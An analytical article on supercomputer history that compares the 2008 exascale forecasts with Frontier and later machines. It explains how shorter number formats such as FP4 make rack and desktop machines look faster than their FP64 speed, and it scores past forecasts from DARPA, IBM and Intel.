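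If the rumours are right, China may have reached exascale a year or two after its target date but before the United States. No published HPL result confirms either rumoured speed. The first exaflop machine on the public list dates from 2022, and the real first could be somewhat earlier, though still too late for the 2018 forecasts to have been right.

### Scoring the 2008 study

Atchley and colleagues, who describe Frontier's design, and two members of the 2008 panel have compared Frontier with the panel's work. The table compares it mainly with the panel's clean-sheet design.

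| | 2008 study | Frontier, 2022 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Not by 2015 within DARPA's limits; "at best 2020ish" on existing trends | May 2022 | Right about 2015; about two years optimistic on the trend |
| Power per exaflop | 67 megawatts | 19 megawatts | Pessimistic by a factor of 3.5 |
| Racks | 583 | 74 | Pessimistic by a factor of 8 |
| Memory | 3.6 petabytes | 10.3 petabytes | Pessimistic by a factor of 3 |
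| Concurrency | 664 million arithmetic units | 530 million threads | About right |
| Time between failures | 24 minutes; 4 hours with parts ten times as reliable | Not much better than 4 hours | Right, for the better parts |

The panel's errors about date and power are related. It designed for 2015 using the chips it expected that year, while Frontier's builders had about six more years of chip development to draw on. The panel seems to have been right that DARPA's machine was impossible in 2015, but too pessimistic about how long it would stay impossible. JASON's 2013 estimate of six to ten years was much better.

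Kogge's later estimate for Linpack counted data movement more carefully than the simple estimate but was less accurate. It came to about 485 picojoules per operation, while Frontier used 19 in total, about 25 times less. Better chips account for some of the difference, and data reuse probably accounts for much of the rest. Kogge's count followed a calculation that used each fetched number in only a couple of operations, while modern HPL software works on large blocks and uses each number many times before putting it back. He was right that moving data takes more energy than arithmetic, but programmers could avoid more of this movement than his example allowed.

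**Racks.** Frontier has 74 cabinets. They are bulky, at 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) each, but counting each as two racks would still give only 148. The builders kept the number low by putting far more power into each cabinet. During the HPL run, each drew about 285 kilowatts on average, compared with 115 in the panel's design. Kogge and Resnick had doubted that anyone could run 600 racks at 258 kilowatts each. Frontier uses liquid cooling to run at even higher power per cabinet, but it needs only about an eighth as many cabinets.

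**Memory.** Each Frontier node has 512 gibibytes of ordinary memory and another 512 of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the graphics processors. Across 9,408 nodes, that makes 5.2 petabytes of each. The high-bandwidth memory can supply about four times as many numbers per operation as the clean-sheet design. The two kinds together hold only around 34 times what JASON gave for a petascale machine, whereas DARPA's definition of exascale called for a thousand times as much.

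**Concurrency.** Frontier has 37,632 graphics processors, each with 220 compute units that run 64 threads at once, for a total of 530 million threads. (Atchley and colleagues give 500,000, evidently a mistake.) Each thread can do two operations per clock tick, so the machine can do about a billion per tick, as the panel had said an exaFLOP machine would need to. The TOP500 entry lists only 8.7 million "cores" because it counts each compute unit as one core.

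**Failures** are the only one of the panel's four obstacles that Atchley and colleagues say Frontier struggles with. Memory and power supplies cause many of the interruptions, as the panel expected. The builders reduced the time lost to failures instead of making failures rare. In the clean-sheet design, saving the whole memory took 40 minutes. Frontier's programs mostly need to save only 15% of the graphics processors' memory each hour, which takes about three minutes. Flash drives inside the nodes can save data even faster. Most programs on Frontier should spend less than 5% of their time saving data, far less than the total loss that Richards and Campbell had feared.

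The panel's physical estimates were mostly too pessimistic, but the one date it gave for an exaflop was too optimistic. An important reason is that the panel's models treated power as the main constraint and left out cost. Prices did not fall a thousandfold, and the Energy Department's budget for each machine was $400–600 million, only four to six times the usual price in 2008. Atchley and colleagues estimate that memory alone accounted for more than 25% of Frontier's cost, and storage for another 15%. With enough money, the designers could have bought more memory.

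### What the engineers did differently

Graphics processors, which the panel's designs left out, supply more than 99% of Frontier's arithmetic. They also made the concurrency problem easier for programmers, who can divide a job among thousands of processors and let each one spread its share over thousands of threads. In OLCF's *Exascale computing's four biggest challenges and how they were overcome* (2021), Al Geist, the facility's chief technology officer, recalls that in 2009 the largest program on record ran about 100,000 operations at once and nobody had much idea how to reach a billion.

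Stacked memory was another departure. Mounting it right next to the processors shortened the distance data had to travel and made transfers about ten times faster. The panel also considered flash storage, but rejected it because it cost too much, used too much power and wore out too quickly. On Frontier, flash makes frequent saving practical.

Government money helped to bring this about. The Energy Department spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies, aimed at cutting the power needed for an exaflop to 20 megawatts and making chips more reliable. This was the kind of programme DARPA's study was meant to inform. The panel had said existing trends were not enough without new research, so it would be unfair to count all the later progress against its forecast.

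LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, reached exascale without graphics processors. It runs on 45,360 conventional processors with 304 cores each, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives it almost the same energy efficiency as Frontier had in 2022. Its peak speed and clock rate imply that each core does 128 operations per clock cycle, whereas the panel's projection for ordinary server chips assumed 8. That assumption, more than the number of cores, made the conventional route look hopeless.

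It is less clear whether Frontier does a thousand times the useful work of a petascale machine. The Energy Department gave up on multiplying every resource by a thousand and instead asked for real programs to run 50 times as fast as on its earlier machines of about 20 petaflops. Atchley and colleagues report five programs that beat this target, with speedups of 70 to 500 times. Some of the gain came from better software. One materials program ran 398 times as fast, but rewriting and tuning its code had made it about 25 times as fast on a single older graphics processor.

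Kogge and Dally were more sceptical and subtitled their comparison "Why so long? and Are We Really There Yet?" They prefer HPCG to HPL as a measure of progress. Frontier reaches 14.05 petaflops on HPCG. LineShine leads the HPCG ranking with 22.00 petaflops, so by this measure the first exaFLOP machine is still a long way off.

### The record in November 2026

Five machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list have reached an exaflop on HPL. The speeds and power figures below come from TOP500, and the last column is their ratio.

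| Machine | Country | Reached 1 exaflop | HPL speed | Power | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 42.2 megawatts | 19.2 |
| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | United States | May 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | United States | May 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER | Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

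Four of the five machines beat the old target of 20 megawatts per exaflop. Aurora uses almost twice that much power per exaflop. Germany's JUPITER is the only one that draws less than 20 megawatts in total, so under a strict reading of the Energy Department's goal, no machine met it until November 2025.

Energy efficiency has improved slowly since Frontier's debut. Three and a half years after Frontier's first run, JUPITER does 21% more operations per joule than Frontier did then. The top speed has doubled in four years, or about 19% a year. Most of LineShine's lead over Frontier comes from using more electricity.

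The TOP500 list of November 2026 had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. The fastest new machine, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place with 0.343 exaflops. ITPro reports that the TOP500's organisers attribute the slow turnover to a shortage of memory and other parts, which AI data centres are buying up, and see no slowdown in the technology itself.

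That makes the TOP500 a worse guide to computing in general than it used to be. It has always left out machines whose owners don't submit results, and those machines now include most of the biggest AI installations and some Chinese supercomputers. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) counts only 18 Chinese systems on the list, against 163 American ones. The list is still a fairly good measure of how fast publicly known FP64 machines are improving, which was the subject of the original roadmaps.

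Simon later said in *Scientific Computing Beyond the Exascale Era* (2022) that he did not expect a machine to reach 10 exaflops on HPL before 2030, because the top systems would cost $750 million to $1 billion each. For this forecast to fail, someone would have to build a machine 4.5 times as fast as LineShine within about three years. At JUPITER's efficiency, that machine would draw 158 megawatts.

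## How fast have supercomputers shrunk?

Machines capable of an FP64 teraflop shrank from filling a hall to fitting on a desk in about 15 years. A single rack has been able to reach an FP64 petaflop since 2022 at the latest, but no desk-sized machine can do so yet, 18 years after the first petaflop machine, and no rack comes near an FP64 exaflop. Popular comparisons suggest much faster shrinking because they use a shorter number format for the smaller machines. This change of format accounts for nearly all of the latest apparent reduction in size, from Frontier to a single AI rack.

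### A teraflop: ASCI Red and the PlayStation 3

Kogge wrote in 2011 that game consoles had reached the performance of earlier supercomputers, and he compared Sony's PlayStation 3 with ASCI Red, the first teraflop machine. The first three rows of the table below are his, and the last two add what he left out.

| | ASCI Red, 1997 | PlayStation 3, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak | 1.8 teraflops | 1.8 teraflops, for the graphics chip |
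| Floor area | 150 square metres | 0.08 square metres |
| Power | 800 kilowatts | under 200 watts |
| FP64 peak | 1.8 teraflops | at best 0.014 teraflops |
| Memory | 594 gigabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |

Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which used it to simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Mattson and Henry, 1998) describes 9,216 Pentium Pro processors in 85 cabinets. Each processor ran at 200 MHz and could finish one floating-point operation per cycle, for a combined peak of 1.8 teraflops. TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists an HPL speed of 1.338 teraflops, or 73% of the peak.

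The console's figure is much weaker. Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) advertised 2 teraflops, with 1.8 from the graphics chip and 0.218 from the main processor, Cell. But the programmable part of the graphics chip could do only about 0.19 teraflops in FP32. The rest of the chip's 1.8 presumably came from circuits hard-wired for graphics tasks such as blending textures, which a physics simulation can't use.

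Cell's 0.218 teraflops was also an FP32 speed. Cell was 14 times slower in FP64, according to Berkeley Lab (2007). *A Rough Guide to Scientific Computing On the Playstation 3* gives a peak of only 14 gigaflops in FP64. At that speed, matching ASCI Red would take about 130 consoles.

Still, when the Berkeley researchers tested Cell on small, hand-tuned pieces of scientific software, it was on average eight times as fast as the ordinary server processors of the time and at least eight times as energy-efficient. Linderman (2010) describes a cluster of 336 PlayStation 3s with a combined FP32 peak of 51.5 teraflops. The cluster cost $361,000, of which the consoles accounted for only 37%.

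By Linderman's figures, scientists could get 153 gigaflops in FP32 from one console, which used about 110 watts. Seven consoles would therefore reach a teraflop on about 770 watts, which a wall outlet can easily supply. ASCI Red's processors had the same peak in FP32 as in FP64, so Kogge's nine-year delay is about right for FP32 if seven consoles count as a desktop machine.

The delay was longer in FP64. NVIDIA's Tesla K20, a graphics card for workstations, reached 1.17 teraflops on 225 watts in late 2012, 15 years after ASCI Red. The FP64 performance of desk machines has not improved steadily since then, because NVIDIA has given a growing share of its chips' area to AI formats. NVIDIA rates the DGX Station, its desk-side machine of 2026, at 1.3 teraflops in FP64, which is less than ASCI Red's peak in 1997.

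### A petaflop: Roadrunner and the DGX machines

IBM built Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine, for Los Alamos National Laboratory. It used 6,480 ordinary AMD processors and 12,960 Cell chips, which were related to the PlayStation 3's processor. According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops in FP64 on 25 May 2008. It filled 296 racks and drew about 2.35 megawatts.

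IBM had to make the console's Cell chip much faster in FP64 before using it in Roadrunner, whose 12,960 Cells would otherwise have peaked at only 0.19 petaflops. In this case the technology moved from the console to the supercomputer, the opposite of the direction expected when supercomputers shrink.

NVIDIA started selling the DGX Spark, a petaflop computer, in 2025. NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* lists it at 150 × 150 × 50.5 millimetres and 1.2 kilograms, so several would fit in a shoebox. Its power supply provides 240 watts, about a ten-thousandth of what Roadrunner used.

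However, a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) describes the petaflop as a theoretical FP4 speed with sparsity, which counts calculations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Without sparsity, the DGX Spark does about half a petaflop in FP4. In FP32 it reaches 31 teraflops, according to the computer seller Exxact, or 3% of a petaflop.

The DGX Station is a stronger candidate. NVIDIA launched the current version at its 2026 developer conference, as Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*, reported. It draws 1.6 kilowatts, and its speed in each format gives a different answer to whether a petaflop fits on a desk:

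| Format | DGX Station's peak | Relative to one petaflop |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20 petaflops | 20 times as fast |
| FP4, dense | 15 petaflops | 15 times as fast |
| FP16, dense | about 2.5 petaflops | 2.5 times as fast |
| FP32 | 0.08 petaflops | 12.5 times too slow |
| FP64 | 0.0013 petaflops | 770 times too slow |

The FP16 figure is half the sparse rating on the datasheet, the usual ratio for that format.

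The FP64 gap is so large partly because NVIDIA designed the DGX Station for AI. A desk machine as efficient as KAIROS, the leader of TOP500's efficiency ranking, would reach about 117 teraflops on 1.6 kilowatts. That is 90 times the DGX Station's FP64 speed but still only about 12% of a petaflop.

Efforts to shrink a supercomputer to a single rack were more successful. In 2022, each of Frontier's cabinets delivered about 15 petaflops in FP64, as much as about 15 Roadrunners. At Frontier's efficiency, a one-petaflop machine would draw 19 kilowatts, which just meets DARPA's old power target for a "departmental" machine.

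### An exaflop: Frontier and the NVL72 racks

In 2024, two years after Frontier's first exaflop run, NVIDIA announced the GB200 NVL72, which it calls "an exascale computer in a single rack". The rack's 72 graphics processors are connected by links fast enough for programs to treat them as one processor. The GB300 NVL72 followed, and Techzine (2026) reported in June that the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was entering volume production. NVIDIA now lists it as available.

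The speeds in this table are peaks in petaflops, so 1,000 is an exaflop:

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 1,440 | 1,440 | 3,600 |
| FP4, dense | 720 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| FP16, dense | 180 | 180 | 288 |
| FP64 | 2.88 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Power | 120–140 kilowatts | 120–140 kilowatts | up to 227 kilowatts |

The GB200 rack reaches an exaFLOP only if the multiplications by zero that it skips are counted. The GB300 rack slightly exceeds an exaFLOP in dense FP4, which doesn't count skipped operations. The power range for these two racks comes from a Korean blog post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, so it is less certain than the rest of the table.

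The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA rates it at 3.6 exaflops for "inference" and 2.5 exaflops for "training", but according to its footnotes, the higher figure is for sparse computation and the lower one for dense. Each GPU does 35 petaflops in dense FP4, so 29 GPUs are enough for an exaflop. Those 29 GPUs' share of the rack's power would be about 90 kilowatts.

None of the three racks reaches an exaflop in FP16. An exaflop in FP64, the precision Frontier was built for, would take 417 Vera Rubin racks and about 95 megawatts. Frontier needed 74 cabinets and 21 megawatts, so the newer hardware would be larger and use more power for the same work.

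The rack draws 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, according to NVIDIA, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same amount. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to a group of 16 racks, or about 310 kilowatts per rack, presumably because the total also covers networking, storage and cooling.

NVIDIA plans to put 40,000 processors in a 100-megawatt site, but at 227 kilowatts per rack they would need 126 megawatts. The plan allows only about 180 kilowatts per rack. It relies on the processors not all running at full power at once, with software moving unused power to the racks that need it. NVIDIA rates the site at 1.4 zettaflops in dense FP4, which is 40,000 times the peak of one processor, but the site probably couldn't sustain that speed.

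### Why one rack has ratings a thousand times apart

Vera Rubin's dense FP4 rating is 1,050 times its FP64 rating. The factor builds up in steps, shown here for a single Rubin processor:

| Format | Peak | Gain over the row below |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, dense | 35,000 teraflops | 2 times |
| FP8, dense | 17,500 teraflops | 4.4 times |
| FP16, dense | 4,000 teraflops | 2 times |
| TF32, dense | 2,000 teraflops | 15 times |
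| FP32 | 130 teraflops | 4 times |
| FP64 | 33 teraflops | |

FP8 is an 8-bit format. TF32 takes up 32 bits in memory, but the chip multiplies with only about as many significant digits as FP16 has.

Most of the steps occur because shorter numbers need smaller circuits. The largest step, from FP32 to TF32, occurs because the chip does FP32 and FP64 arithmetic in general-purpose units but handles the shorter formats in matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so the chip reads each number once and uses it in four multiplications. This reuse, which increases with block size, saves much of the energy and wiring that a general-purpose unit uses to move numbers. Neural networks benefit far more than many scientific programs because they consist mostly of such block multiplications.

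Chip designers also choose how much area each number format gets. The GB200 and GB300 racks use the same generation of technology, but in the GB300 NVIDIA raised dense FP4 speed by half, kept FP16 speed the same, and cut FP64 speed by a factor of 29, from 2.88 petaflops to 0.1. Vera Rubin restores most of the FP64 speed but is still slower than the GB200 rack in that format.

Emulation can narrow the gap by letting a Rubin processor do about 200 teraflops of FP64 matrix arithmetic, six times its native speed. A full rack would then reach about 14 petaflops, close to the speed of a Frontier cabinet, though emulated results don't count for the TOP500.

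### The delays at constant format

Here are the three popular comparisons with the number format held at FP64:

| Speed | Popular comparison | Apparent delay | Delay in FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teraflop, hall to desk | ASCI Red (1997) to PlayStation 3 (2006) | 9 years | 15 years |
| Petaflop, hall to desk | Roadrunner (2008) to DGX Spark (2025) | 17 years | over 18 years so far |
| Exaflop, hall to rack | Frontier (2022) to GB200 NVL72 (2024) | 2 years | over 4 years so far |

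The third row also shows less shrinkage than the other two, because it stops at a rack. An FP64 petaflop took up to 14 years to shrink to that size. Supercomputers reached an exaflop earlier in FP16. Summit, Frontier's predecessor, already had an FP16 peak of about 3 exaflops in 2018, and eight years later the Vera Rubin rack has reached 0.288 exaflops.

The FP64 delays are getting longer, partly because energy efficiency is improving more slowly. Tech Monitor put ASCI Red's peak power at 850 kilowatts, or about 1.6 million operations per joule on HPL. Roadrunner reached 437 million, about 280 times as many, 11 years later. KAIROS reaches 73.28 billion, 168 times Roadrunner's figure, but that gain took about 18 years. The doubling time for efficiency rose from 16 months to roughly two and a half years.

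Each milestone machine also used more power than the last. Matching ASCI Red's performance on the 1.6 kilowatts of a wall outlet required hardware about 530 times more efficient, and matching Roadrunner's required about 1,500 times. Matching Frontier's would require about 13,000 times. A forecaster who assumes that every milestone takes equally long to reach a desktop machine overlooks both trends.

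Small machines have much less memory than supercomputers with comparable speed ratings. Roadrunner had 80 terabytes, 625 times as much as the DGX Spark. Frontier has almost 140 times as much as the Vera Rubin rack, counting the memory attached to both CPUs and GPUs. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes up for some of the difference, but this isn't an option for simulations that require FP64.

Memory bandwidth has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. ASCI Red could run at its peak if a program used each FP64 number about six times after fetching it from memory. Programs must use each FP4 number about 900 times to reach the dense peak of either the DGX Spark or the Vera Rubin rack. Large matrix multiplications allow that much reuse, but many other programs don't, so they run far below the advertised speed.

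### Chips, bits and watts

A rack's speed is its energy efficiency times its power draw. Gains in efficiency can be split into those from better chips and those from shorter number formats. KAIROS makes this split possible because it shows how efficient FP64 machines became when their builders cared about FP64.

The calculation for Roadrunner goes as follows. An average Roadrunner rack did 3.5 teraflops in FP64 on 7.9 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin rack does 2,520 petaflops in dense FP4 on 227 kilowatts, about 730,000 times as much. Going from Roadrunner to KAIROS improved FP64 efficiency by a factor of 168. Vera Rubin does 151 times as many operations per joule in FP4 as KAIROS does in FP64. The rest comes from running each rack at 29 times the power. The same method works for Frontier's cabinets:

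| Source of the gain in speed per rack | Roadrunner to Vera Rubin, 2008–2026 | Frontier to Vera Rubin, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 168 times | 1.4 times |
| Fewer bits | 151 times | 151 times |
| More power per rack | 29 times | 0.8 times |
| Total | about 730,000 times | about 170 times |

Over 18 years, better chips and lower-precision arithmetic each contributed a little over seven doublings of performance per rack, and extra power contributed almost five. Since Frontier, nearly all of the gain has come from lower precision, because Frontier's cabinets already drew more power than a Vera Rubin rack and FP64 efficiency has risen by only 40%.

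Besides the format itself, the "fewer bits" row covers the matrix units and the chip area that NVIDIA took away from FP64. It is also somewhat inflated because Vera Rubin's speed is a peak and KAIROS's is a measurement. With Vera Rubin's own FP64 speed as the reference, better chips account for a factor of only 24 from Roadrunner onward, and fewer bits for 1,050. The first split is probably fairer, since Vera Rubin's FP64 speed reflects NVIDIA's priorities more than what current chips can do.

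NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack is 1.6 times as fast as its GB200 rack in dense FP16. By valley.town's estimates, rack power rose by almost the same factor, from 120–140 kilowatts to 180–220, so FP16 efficiency barely improved. In dense FP4 the newer rack is 3.5 times as fast, which means that efficiency more than doubled by the same estimates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA raised the Rubin processor's power limit from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to make it faster.

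Using fewer bits per number gives a mostly one-time performance gain. Going from 64 bits to 4 took four halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. Designers also introduce matrix units and sparsity only once, although later versions can refine them.

Increasing the power per rack saves floor space but not energy, and it works only as long as the cooling keeps up. Desk machines can't shrink any further this way. The PlayStation 3 drew less than 200 watts, and the DGX Station, which draws eight times as much, is already at the limit of a wall outlet. Of the three sources of shrinkage, only better chips can keep making desk machines smaller, and in FP64 they now take about 25 years to deliver a factor of a thousand.

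## How accurate were forecasts of small, fast machines?

Most near-term forecasts that depended on a new technology were too optimistic. Their targets were either met at least two years late or not met at all. One long-range forecast was too cautious. In 2013, IBM researchers hoped for a petaflop desktop computer by 2060, but NVIDIA offered one, at FP16 precision, in 2020.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
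|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: FP64 petaflop in one rack on 57 kilowatts | 2010 | 2018 | 2020 |
| DARPA: 50 billion FP64 operations per joule | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 |
| IBM: a rack-sized supercomputer in a sugar cube | 2010 | 2020–2025 | Not built |
| IBM: a petaflop on a desk | 2013 | 2060 | FP16 in 2020, FP64 not yet |
| Intel: AI training 100 times as fast | 2016 | 2020 | About 6 times the peak speed, then cancelled |
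| DARPA: three-dimensional chips over 50 times as fast | 2017 | 2021 | Prototype about 4 times as fast, 2025 |
| NVIDIA: Kyber rack | 2025 | 2027 | Reportedly 2028 |

### DARPA's petaflop rack

In 2010, DARPA turned the middle size class of the 2008 study into the Ubiquitous High Performance Computing (UHPC) programme. In insideHPC's *UHPC Revisited* (2010), its manager, William Harrod, gave the targets as a petaflop in one cabinet, less than 57 kilowatts including cooling, and 50 billion operations per joule. The petaflop had to be a Linpack result, so it would be measured in FP64. According to *Georgia Tech Engaged in $100 Million DARPA Program to Develop Next Generation* (2010), the cabinet was to be 24 inches wide so that the armed forces could install it on aircraft or carry it onto a battlefield.

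The two power targets don't match. The efficiency target implies 20 kilowatts for a petaflop, as in the 2008 study, while the rack target of a petaflop on 57 kilowatts needs only 17.5 billion operations per joule. Cooling may explain part of the gap. The efficiency target required nearly three times the efficiency of the rack target, and both were far above the best supercomputer of the time, which Harrod put at 0.722 billion operations per joule.

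Like the 2008 panel, Harrod thought ordinary progress would not be enough, so DARPA refused to consider proposals that only improved on existing machines. Computer makers were less convinced. Thomas Sterling, who had worked on the research behind the programme, said in insideHPC's *DARPA and UHPC* that senior engineers had told him the mass market would decide which components got built. He replied that relying on small steps was riskier if they could not reach the target.

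DARPA picked four teams, led by Intel, NVIDIA, MIT and Sandia (Feldman, 2010, *DARPA Sets Ubiquitous HPC Program in Motion*). The Register (2010) put the contracts at a total of $76.6 million, of which NVIDIA said it received $25 million. The call for proposals mentioned a thousandfold gain by 2015, but the working schedule was slower, with a complete design and simulation planned for 2014 and a full prototype for 2018 (Zverina, 2010, *SDSC Part of DARPA Program to Deliver Extreme Scale Supercomputer*). DARPA had not yet awarded the prototype contracts.

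The UHPC programme seems never to have been completed. In February 2012, Sterling thought it was unlikely to outlast the first of its four phases, according to element14's *Exascale expert says US efforts have failed*. DARPA had already cancelled a companion programme shortly after making the awards. Sterling blamed "strong resistance to considering revolutionary approaches", although UHPC had excluded all other approaches.

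DARPA's *Power Efficiency Revolution For Embedded Computing Technologies* describes a later programme for small military computers. Like the rack, these needed to perform at least 50 billion operations per joule, and they would probably need to reach 75 billion before long. Systems at the time achieved about 1 billion. NVIDIA's *Government Projects* says the company won a contract under the programme in late 2012.

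Machines built outside the UHPC program eventually met both of its targets. In November 2020, TOP500 listed the JUWELS Booster, at Thomas Lippert's centre in Jülich, at 44.1 petaflops and 1.76 megawatts. It fills about 40 racks, so each rack averages about 1.1 petaflops and 44 kilowatts, which leaves some room for cooling under DARPA's limit. No machine met the efficiency target until Frontier debuted in May 2022. The rack target was therefore met two years after the planned prototype was due, and the efficiency target four years after.

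The sceptical computer makers were largely right about how such machines would be built. Both machines run on graphics processors, which NVIDIA and AMD could afford to develop because they sell them in large numbers for games and AI. Programs on both machines still mostly use MPI, the standard way for processors to exchange messages, although Harrod had expected his teams to break its "stranglehold". He did rank the risks correctly, considering the petaflop cabinet much less risky than making the machine reliable and easy to program.

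Intel set its own team the harder goal of cutting the energy per computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. KAIROS does 101 times as many operations per joule as the machine Harrod cited, so the improvement over 16 years just reaches the bottom of that range.

### IBM's sugar cube and electronic blood

In November 2010, Bruno Michel of IBM's Zurich laboratory predicted "a supercomputer in a sugar cube" within 10 to 15 years. According to *Sugar cube size supercomputers* (Messina, 2010), he argued that the transistors in a standard chip weigh about a milligram, but cooling them takes about a kilogram of equipment. He concluded that most of a computer's bulk does no computing and that better cooling could remove it.

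Michel wanted to stack processors on top of one another, which shortens the wires between them and saves some of the energy used to move data. But stacking also traps heat. Ten chips of one square centimetre that give off 100 watts each produce a kilowatt, while the top of the stack is still only one square centimetre. Michel's solution was to pump water between the layers, through channels not much wider than a human hair, so that every chip has its own cooled surface. His team had built a stack of four processors and, separately, Aquasar, a rack of more conventional water-cooled servers that he expected to shrink to the size of a sugar cube.

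The deadline passed in 2025 without such a machine, although the computing part did shrink on schedule. Aquasar ran at about 6 teraflops. NVIDIA's H100 processor of 2022 peaks at 67 teraflops in FP64 matrix arithmetic, and its main chip takes up less than a cubic centimetre. But the H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its chip still needs a board, power supply and cooling many times its size, which is the bulk that Michel wanted to remove.

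The forecast was also less bold than it sounds, because "supercomputer" can refer to machines of very different speeds. At KAIROS's efficiency, a 6-teraflop cube would give off about 80 watts, which water could easily carry away, while a petaflop cube would give off 13.6 kilowatts. Removing that much heat would take about five litres of water a minute, flowing through a block the size of a fingertip and warming by 40 °C.

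Three years later, Michel and his colleague Patrick Ruch showed a prototype that used one liquid for both cooling and power. Electrodes charge the liquid, an electrolyte, and a pump sends it to the chips, where it delivers power and absorbs heat. This matters for stacks because power normally enters a chip through hundreds of metal contacts on its surface, and a processor in the middle of a stack has little room for them. Michel compared the liquid to blood, which supplies the brain with energy and cools it through the same vessels. According to Electronics Cooling, the brain runs on about 20 watts, while some supercomputers devote 99% of their volume to power and cooling.

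IBM hoped to use this technology to shrink a petaflop computer to the size of a desktop PC by 2060, and New Electronics' *IBM computer runs on ‘electronic blood’* gives the same date. In shorter number formats, NVIDIA reached that goal decades early. Its DGX Station of 2020 had four processors with a combined dense peak of 1.25 petaflops in FP16, and the much smaller DGX Spark of 2025 reaches a petaflop in sparse FP4. Neither machine used electronic blood or stacked processors. Most of their speed came from shorter number formats and matrix units, which IBM's forecast did not account for.

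The Electronics Cooling forecast also started from an inflated size, half a football field for a petaflop machine. That figure was already out of date in 2013, when Titan, the fastest American supercomputer, delivered 17.6 petaflops from 200 cabinets, or about 11 cabinets per petaflop.

The forecast cannot yet be judged in FP64, the precision that "petaflop computer" implied in 2013. Running a petaflop on the 1.6 kilowatts of a wall outlet would require 8.5 times KAIROS's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every two and a half years, its average pace since Roadrunner, machines will reach that level in the mid-2030s. At the slower pace since Frontier, they will reach it in about 2055, which would make IBM's date fairly accurate.

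*At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin HPC, an FP64 processor for scientific simulation, will ship in 2028 with more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the current Rubin. If FP64 speed rises in proportion to the number of cores, reaching a petaflop will still take about 17 of these processors, far more than a wall outlet can power.

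Announcements still omit the number format. According to Qazinform's *NVIDIA unveils new AI factory design, robotics and safety tools*, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang presented a compact computer, RTX Spark, in October 2026 with "one petaflop of performance" and compared it with the DGX-1 that NVIDIA delivered to OpenAI in 2016. The DGX-1 peaked at 170 teraflops in FP16. If RTX Spark's petaflop is sparse FP4, like the DGX Spark's, a like-for-like comparison would remove most of the apparent sixfold gain.

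### Nervana and three-dimensional chips

In an online debate about when machine intelligence would arrive, a participant who thought AI hardware was speeding up cited a promise from Intel and another from DARPA.

Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and promised that by 2020 it would train neural networks 100 times as fast as the best graphics processors of 2016. In October 2017, Intel's chief executive said the company was on track to exceed that goal. The reasoning was that a chip designed only for neural networks could leave out a graphics processor's other functions.

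Intel launched its Nervana training chip in late 2019, with a peak of 119 teraflops in a 16-bit format. That was about six times the peak of NVIDIA's best processor of 2016, which reached about 21 in FP16. Peak speed is only a rough guide to training time, but the difference between the two can't plausibly account for another factor of 17. NVIDIA had meanwhile added matrix units to its own processors and reached 125 teraflops in 2017. Intel bought a rival chip designer, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in December 2019 and stopped developing the Nervana training chip within weeks.

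NVIDIA achieved the hundredfold gain about four years later than forecast. Each processor in its GB200 rack, announced in 2024, peaks at 2.5 petaflops in dense FP16, 119 times the 2016 figure. Each also draws about four times as much power, so the gain per joule is about 30-fold.

DARPA's promise was about chips with several layers of transistors and memory built one on top of another on the same wafer. This stacking is more radical than Michel's, which joined finished chips. Very short vertical wires link the layers, so data no longer has to travel to a separate memory chip. DARPA began the programme in 2017 and wanted a chip made in an old 90-nanometre factory to outperform a flat 7-nanometre chip by more than 50 times. In the debate, this goal was described as a speedup of more than 50 times and a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency by 2021.

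No such chip went on sale. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and two other universities presented a prototype made at SkyWater, the American chip manufacturer that had worked on DARPA's programme. It ran about four times as fast as a comparable flat chip. This was progress on a difficult manufacturing problem, but it came four years after the deadline and achieved less than a tenth of the promised speedup.

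The same participant estimated that the performance of specialised AI hardware was growing by a factor of 4 to 10 a year. Even at the low end, performance would have grown about 260,000-fold between NVIDIA's 2017 processor and the Rubin of 2026. It actually grew 32-fold in FP16, or 280-fold if the newer chip uses FP4. An opponent in the debate, who expected at most a 40-fold improvement over ten years, was much closer. The optimist had relied partly on NVIDIA's claim that one of its 2018 machines trained networks ten times as fast as its predecessor. The opponent pointed out that this machine had only twice the peak speed and cost almost three times as much.

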